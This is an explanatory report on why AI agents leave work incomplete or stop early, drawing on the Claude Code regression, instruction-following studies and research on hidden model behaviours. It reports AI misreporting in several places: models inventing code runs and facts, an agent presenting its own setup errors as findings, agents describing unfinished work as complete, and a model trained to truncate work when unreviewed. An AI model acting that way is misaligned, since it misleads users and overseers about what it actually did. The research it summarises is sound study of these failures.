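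The software was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. Claude carried on working but increasingly lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Although the change was meant to save tokens, it used more of them, because the deletions stopped the stored text from matching and each turn needed fresh processing. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected.

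Idle sessions are common for some users, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. The developer Simon Willison had 11 open when he wrote about the bug and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones (Willison, 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

The bug made Claude lose its reasoning after producing it, but put no pressure on the model to be brief. To a user, however, an agent that has lost half its plan looks much like one that never made a full plan. Anthropic says the three changes together looked like a broad and inconsistent decline because they reached different people at different times. Its staff and evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first.

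Of the three changes, only the lower effort could have affected users between March 4 and March 25. The word limits were in place for four days, starting long after complaints had begun.

### What users measured

Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The most detailed measurements came from a complaint that Stella Laurenzo filed on GitHub, with data analysis by Ben Vanik (Agent Hypervisor, *Thinking Depth Regression*, 2026). The report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1. Claude wrote the report's text from the logs.

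| Measure | January 30 – February 12 | February 13 – March 7 | March 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Whole-file rewrites, as a share of changes | 4.9% | not reported | 10.0% |

The agent had begun editing files without reading them first. But it also rewrote whole files twice as often as before, and a rewrite takes more output tokens than a small edit, so a general tendency to save tokens wouldn't explain the increase.

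A change in early March hid the reasoning text from the logs, so Vanik estimated its length from the signature that comes with each block of reasoning. In 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters before February 9 to 720 in late February and 600 after March 12.

Early stops appear in the data too. Vanik's team had a script that searched the agent's messages for more than 30 phrases, such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue?", and made the agent carry on when it found one. It fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. However, each phrase went into the script after an incident, so the script may not have existed during the good period, which weakens the comparison. The report's categories add up to 149, and 73 of those were attempts to disown an error. Only 62 concerned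 stopping, asking permission to continue or putting the work off to another session.

The work also changed over the same months. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In March the user ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, and requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The percentages imply that the good period contained about 1,200 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the later periods. Some of the decline could come from harder or less familiar tasks and from less supervision, though the report attributes it to shorter reasoning.

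Cherny replied on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny, that hiding the reasoning affected only the display and not how much the model reasoned, so someone analysing local logs could easily mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This doesn't explain the steepest part of the drop, which came before the reasoning was hidden and which Cherny didn't dispute. He named two changes that could have contributed. One was the lower default effort, which he dated to March 3. The other was adaptive thinking, in which the model sets the length of its own reasoning, and which arrived with Opus 4.6 on February 9.

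The February change fits the measurements better than any of the three faults in Anthropic's later account, which all began in March or April. Vanik's baseline for reasoning length ends on February 8, the day before adaptive thinking became the default. But a new model also came out that month, so their effects can't be separated in the logs.

In another exchange, Cherny read five transcripts from a user who had effort set to high throughout. Claude had made up facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, on turns where it did no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny said the company was investigating and suggested turning off adaptive thinking. The transcripts show that a model can reason too little even when effort is set to high, though there were only five of them and made-up facts aren't omissions. Anthropic's April 23 account doesn't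 list this among its causes.

InfoQ reports that the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, did not change during the episode. Anthropic states that its programming interface and the layer that runs the models were unaffected. The three listed faults therefore came from the software and settings around the model, and Anthropic could undo each of them without retraining.

### Whether Anthropic was saving money

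Anthropic says it lowered effort because of delay and usage limits, and added the prompt line because of wordiness. It also says it never intentionally degrades its models. In his earlier reply, Cherny also mentioned cost, calling medium effort a "sweet spot on the intelligence-latency/cost curve" and saying that it improved token efficiency.

A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that delay was a convenient excuse for making idle sessions as cheap as possible. Claude Code subscribers pay a flat fee, so Anthropic had the same incentive to cut serving costs that OpenAI had with ChatGPT Plus in 2023. Subscribers' usage limits apply to the same tokens that Anthropic pays to process, so any change that makes an allowance last longer also makes the subscriber cheaper to serve. We therefore can't infer Anthropic's motive from the decision alone.

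Heavy users can be expensive. In Vanik's report, one user's tokens for March have an estimated list price of $42,121, against $400 in subscription fees. That estimate uses Anthropic's prices for the older Opus 4.1, and at Opus 4.6 prices, which were a third as high, it would be about $14,000. The list price isn't what the tokens cost Anthropic to produce, but the gap between it and the fees is wide enough to make the incentive real.

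Anthropic was also short of computing capacity that spring. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reported that Anthropic's API had recently been available only 98.95% of the time and that hourly spot prices for GPUs had risen 48%. Anthropic told Fortune that computing power was a constraint across the industry. The Decoder infers a link between this shortage and the changes in Claude Code.

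If Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy, reasoning should be shorter at those hours. Vanik's logs allow a rough check. After March 8, the median reasoning block was about 589 characters during Pacific working hours and 485 outside them, the reverse of what some users had suspected. The report still concludes that reasoning had become sensitive to load, because the ratio between the best and worst hours had grown from 2.6 to 8.8. That growth depends on two early-morning hours, which contain only 13 and 50 of the more than 10,000 blocks. Without those hours, the ratio is 2.6 again, so the data give no good evidence that Anthropic shortened reasoning under load.

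A clearer case of shorter answers under load comes from late 2024, when the Claude app put some users into a concise mode at times of high demand. This was a setting applied at the time of use and did not change the model itself. It shows that a company will shorten answers to cope with demand, but it isn't evidence that those answers left out anything the user had asked for.

### Training models to use fewer tokens

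Developers also say they train models to use fewer tokens. Anthropic's April 23 account lists model training, prompting and product changes among the tools it used to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) says the model has "been trained to complete tasks in fewer tokens with fewer retries". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer output tokens, so customers can do more within their usage limits.

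These statements document an aim that nobody had on record for GPT-4 Turbo, but they don't reveal the method. A developer could apply a length penalty, choose shorter examples, or train the model to make fewer mistakes. A model that gets the code right the first time saves tokens without leaving anything out. OpenAI's mention of fewer retries suggests that at least some of the saving comes from making fewer mistakes.

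GPT-6 Astra was trained to save tokens, but according to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, it tends to give detailed responses and often tests small changes more than necessary. It also sometimes stops when the user expects it to continue, which OpenAI attributes to its habit of asking questions when the answer could change the result. One of the guide's suggested prompts tells the model not to settle for a partial solution "to save time, effort or tokens". This shows that OpenAI considers such a shortcut possible, but not how often the model takes it or why.

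Complaints of early stopping have continued with the newest models. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) describes early testers' reports that GPT-6.2 sometimes declared tasks complete too soon. OpenAI replied that some of the testers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that it could still improve. These reports don't establish that training the model to use fewer tokens caused the early stopping. The same testers also complained of unproductive loops, which waste tokens, and nobody has published a comparison with a version trained without that aim.

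## Incomplete work that length pressure does not explain

When a user asks for a 50-word product description that follows ten rules, including a banned letter and three required words, models often break at least one rule. Breaking a rule saves a few tokens at most, so a length penalty barely rewards it. Several other omissions that users call laziness also save too little text for length pressure to be the obvious cause.

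### Many instructions at once

If a model carries out each instruction with probability $p$, and a failure on one doesn't affect the others, its chance of carrying out all $k$ instructions is

$$P = p^k.$$

If a model follows each instruction 95% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 60% chance of following all of ten instructions and a 36% chance of following all of twenty. To get all ten right nine times out of ten, it needs to be about 99% reliable on each. A model that is equally reliable on ten requested items can therefore still miss one, and the user may think it skipped that item to save effort.

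*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested ten models with up to ten instructions for a text and up to six for a program, and found that performance fell consistently as the number of instructions rose. The researchers could predict performance to within about 10% from that number alone, even for combinations they hadn't used to fit the prediction.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 newer models between one and 12 rules to follow in a single text. In one example, the model had to write a short essay on renewable energy that avoided the letter "e", had exactly three paragraphs, used no word longer than eight letters and included "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Where a rule set a word count, the target was 40 to 60 words. Simple programs checked every rule, so the scores don't depend on another model's judgement.

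| Model | Individual rules satisfied | Texts satisfying every rule | Number of rules at which fewer than half the texts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |

The percentages cover prompts with one to 12 rules. GPT-5.5 did best, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

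Extra rules also made each individual rule harder to satisfy. Averaged over all the models, the share of individual rules satisfied was close to

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}.$$

At eight rules this is about 41%, while only 5.7% of texts satisfied all eight. (Multiplying 41% by itself eight times gives less than 0.1%. The real figure is presumably higher because a few strong models account for most of the successes.)

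Each added rule reduced success on rules about structure, such as the number of paragraphs, about twice as much as on rules about words. Vasileva also gave partial credit, so a response with 48 words instead of 50 scored about 0.96. Success fell fastest on the rules where models earned partial credit but missed the exact target, which suggests that they understood the rule but lost track of it while writing. Asking the models to plan first didn't help, and letting them correct themselves or make five attempts delayed the collapse by only one or two rules.

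Three of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, often left out the tags that marked their answer. The checking program then scored the whole reply, including any reasoning, so their results may partly reflect bad formatting. More importantly, a broken rule isn't always missing work. An essay that contains a forbidden letter is still a whole essay, and the closest thing to an omission in this test is a missing required word. The results show that giving models many demands at once is enough to make them comply only in part, but not how often a model drops a section from a long report for this reason.

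Researchers disagree somewhat about why the demands are hard to combine. Vasileva found that failures on different rules were nearly independent. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) attributes the difficulty to interference between instructions. It tested all 231 pairs from a set of instructions on three commercial models and excluded 15 pairs that were logically impossible. Roughly 12% of the rest failed far more often than their separate failure rates predicted. (The reported confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, lies just below that figure, so the estimate should be treated with some caution.) The two findings are compatible if most instructions combine without trouble and a minority clash. Clashes should be easier to fix than independent failures, because a developer can reword the instructions. In the 2026 paper, having a model rewrite the whole set once, in advance, helped weak models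 a lot but did not help strong ones.

Repeating one task many times seems to be easier for models than following many different rules. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested models on prompts that each contained many items. In one task, for example, models judged the mood of every film review in a set and then gave an overall answer. Performance fell only slightly at around 20 to 100 items.

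If models leave work unfinished because a request makes too many demands, they should omit more as the number of demands grows, even when the requested length stays the same. They should omit less when the request is split over several prompts, although the total output would probably grow. Length pressure predicts neither result. It should lead models to drop the parts that take the most text, whereas a model given too many demands might just as easily drop a one-line disclaimer.

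GPT-4o left out topics in Ma and Liu's tests. A habit of writing to a certain length could explain this, but so could a modest chance of losing each topic.

### Early endings and stubs from pretraining

Some models end their answers too early, even before any training on human preferences. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* compared the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of three models, using 100 answers to each of 100 prompts in four kinds of task. Pretrained models sometimes continued the prompt as a piece of text instead of doing the task, which the researchers call a completion trap.

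One prompt described Clara, a student with a part-time job and a heavy course load, and asked for a creative solution to her problem. The pretrained Llama model wrote only "How can she decide what steps she should take to solve her problem?" The pretrained Gemma model added a note about partial credit for good ideas. Neither continuation offered a solution, though both could plausibly come next on a worksheet.

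Similarly, the models probably gave empty answers to coding prompts because they treated the mark that closes a code block as the end of the document. The researchers deleted the mark from the prompts so that the models would write code. A length penalty can't explain this failure, since these models never had one, and a three-character mark doesn't change how much work the task requires.

After fine-tuning, average story lengths, calculated from the published figures, rose from about 350 tokens to 550 for Qwen and from about 330 to 1,120 for Gemma, but fell from about 660 to 440 for Llama. Llama's starting average was higher partly because about 3% of the pretrained model's stories ran on until they hit the 4,000-token limit, while none of the fine-tuned model's did. Pretrained models tend to stop too early or too late, and fine-tuning evidently corrects much of this.

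That correction limits how much these early endings can explain. Users of commercial assistants rarely use a purely pretrained model, and the researchers give examples of completion traps but no rates. The habit may survive in unusual contexts. Claude's empty replies after tool results look similar, although Anthropic traces those to a pattern in the conversation. In both cases, how the input ends should matter more than the length of the work. A developer can check this by changing the last few characters of a prompt.

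Pretraining also exposes models to unfinished code. Programmers write empty functions and "to do" comments when they plan to return to a problem or want to leave an exercise for a tutorial's readers. A model that imitates them should put placeholders where people put them, for example at error handling or a login check, even if the missing code is short. This fits *Athena*'s placeholders, which stood where a few lines of navigation logic belonged. Imitation doesn't explain why the model in *Athena* left such comments after being told not to, unless the habit is strong or the model can't write the code. A direct test would train two models on the same programs, one with the placeholders left in and one with them replaced by working code, and compare how often each model leaves a placeholder.

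### When a comment is the right output

Some code editors prompt the model to write only the lines it is changing and to replace each unchanged stretch with a comment such as "existing code". A second program, which may be a smaller model, then merges the changed lines into the original file.

In the example of the 300-line file with one changed function, the first model writes about 210 tokens and the user still gets all 300 lines. If a model writes the same 210 tokens in an ordinary chat, the user gets only 20 lines of code and a comment. The same text therefore counts as truncated work only if nothing fills in the rest of the file afterward.

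Even with a merging program, an "existing code" comment works only if the original file contains the missing text and that text should stay as it is. The comment can stand for unchanged code between two functions, but it usually doesn't work inside a new function, because there is no earlier version to copy from. The edit also has to include enough surrounding lines to show where it belongs. Otherwise, if a file contains two nearly identical functions, the merging program may change the wrong one.

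In Aider's tests, GPT-4 Turbo left a note inside a new function to include the original method body, which was elsewhere in the file. A model that merges edits might have found and copied the body, but Aider applied the edit literally, so the function stayed empty.

A model that has learned this convention could mistakenly use it where no merging program exists. If so, telling the model what will happen to its output should help. For example, a prompt might explain that the reply will overwrite the file on disk. If the model then writes out every line, the file's length was not the obstacle. Such an explanation should do less to change a habit of brevity, especially for long files. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement with diffs is some evidence that it had mistaken the format.

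The two explanations overlap, however. Developers use this convention largely because a short edit is cheaper and faster than a whole file. The wish to save tokens can therefore explain why the convention exists, even when a model uses it in the wrong place because of confusion about the format.

The convention also can't explain omissions with no marker. After training with a length penalty, the small model dropped methods the user already had, but it left no marker for a merging program to act on.

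### Hard steps and first attempts

Suppose a user asks for a note-taking app that needs 400 lines of routine code for the screens and a ten-line function that decides what to do when two devices have edited the same note. The model writes all 400 lines but leaves "resolve conflicts here" in place of the function. At ten tokens a line, it has written 4,000 tokens for the screens and saved about 100 by omitting the function. A model under length pressure could have saved far more by abbreviating the screens, so the model probably omitted the function because it was hard to write.

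This inference is weaker for a model that reasons before it answers. Ten difficult lines might take 5,000 tokens of reasoning, and most length penalties and token budgets count those tokens too. Leaving out the function would then save more tokens than leaving out the screens. If the model spends thousands of tokens on the conflict problem and still leaves the gap, it probably couldn't solve the problem. If it never tries, the cause could be either inability or length pressure.

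Faking a step saves even less than omitting it, because an invented result takes about as many tokens to write as a real one. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of running any. Earlier researchers had found this only through a large automated search for prompts that trigger odd behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used a different method to test whether the tendency was already in the model:

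1. They collected blatant examples of the behaviour and fine-tuned the model on them through an adapter, a small set of added weights.
2. They let the training change only a random share of those weights, which makes a new habit hard to learn.
3. They compared the result with what the model did after training on the same examples with the whole adapter.

With 5% of the weights, the model invented code runs at 64% of the full level. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search hadn't found. This suggests that the model already tended to invent results, though the experiment doesn't show where the tendency came from. It could have come from a grader that rewarded convincing reports without checking them, or from pretraining on text in which people describe running code.

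Agents on longer tasks also stop at work that isn't good enough. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October results, in which the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

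Relying on a first attempt saves tokens, so length pressure could explain this finding. But a model may also keep its first attempt because it can't tell that the result is poor. One of the October examples suggests this. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models. This was an error of judgement, because Astra didn't recognise that its own set-up had caused the failures. Claude Fable 5.1 failed a design task by cramming too much into a chart, which is hard to blame on pressure to be brief.

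Agents can also fall short after using a lot of computing time. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gains. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise".

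An agent that stops early because of poor judgement should continue if a reliable check shows that the work has failed, whereas an agent that stops because of length pressure should stop anyway. In the long programming tasks described earlier, agents typically stopped when the visible tests passed but sometimes stopped with known failures, so poor judgement can't explain every case.

### Asking the model why it stopped

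Users often ask a model why it left something out, and it usually gives a reason. An experiment by Kane and colleagues shows that such reasons may be unreliable. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to stop partway through lists and a control copy to finish them, then pressed both to explain the habit.

The first copy learned to be lazy only when its hidden instructions indicated that nobody would review the answer. Its training examples were lists of 8 to 14 simple items, such as support tickets to sort into categories. The example answers covered about 25–60% of the items when the instructions ruled out a review, and all of them when the instructions mentioned a review or left the subject out. In one example, the model sorts six of ten tickets and ends without comment.

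The model learned this habit by imitation, without a length penalty or token budget. If a commercial model had learned something similar, a sentence about review should change how much of the same list it finishes. Length pressure gives no reason to expect that change. But the researchers built the habit on purpose, so their result shows only that a model can learn one, not that any commercial model has.

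To get explanations, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of ten prompts from both copies. In five prompts, a user asked about the habit and the researchers supplied the start of the reply, for example "Honestly, the real reason I truncate multi-item tasks is". The other five were openings of documents about an assistant with this habit, such as a bug report, for the model to continue. A second model judged whether each answer admitted the habit, described it recognisably or proposed a plausible cause.

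The copy that finished its lists gave such answers about as often as the copy that didn't. An explanation therefore says almost nothing about whether a model has the habit. In terms of probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{habit} \mid \text{explanation})}{P(\text{no habit} \mid \text{explanation})} = \frac{P(\text{habit})}{P(\text{no habit})} \times \frac{P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{habit})}{P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{no habit})}.$$

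If both kinds of model are equally likely to give an explanation, the last fraction is 1 and the explanation does not change the odds. It is even weaker evidence of what caused the habit.

The test was harsh because the supplied openings were worded as if the model had the habit, and the model only had to complete the sentence. An open question might distinguish the two copies better. The judge also accepted any plausible cause, so the results don't show whether the lazy copy named the true trigger, the absence of review, more often than the control did. Qwen3-8B is also small, and larger models may explain their own behaviour better.

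Ordinary complaints are often just as leading, though. A user who asks "Why are you being so lazy?" assumes that the model is being lazy. If the model replies that it was trying to save tokens, it may be repeating an explanation that is common in its training data.

The researchers' fine-tuning method did separate the two copies, because the lazy one learned faster from blatant examples of laziness. But it worked less well for this habit than for others. Most behaviours showed the clearest difference when the researchers trained 3–10% of the weights, while laziness needed 10–50%. With 5%, even the copy that already had the habit struggled to extend it to ordinary prompts. The researchers suspect this is because the task involves lists, while the other behaviours all appear in prose. An outside auditor would also need permission to fine-tune the model.

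Developers and users can still use a model's explanation to decide what to test. If the stated reason is a token budget, the developer can raise it and repeat the task. If the stated reason is an unclear request, the user can reword the request. Asking what is missing is usually more useful than asking why, because the user can check the reply against the original request. This check is necessary because agents often describe unfinished work as complete.
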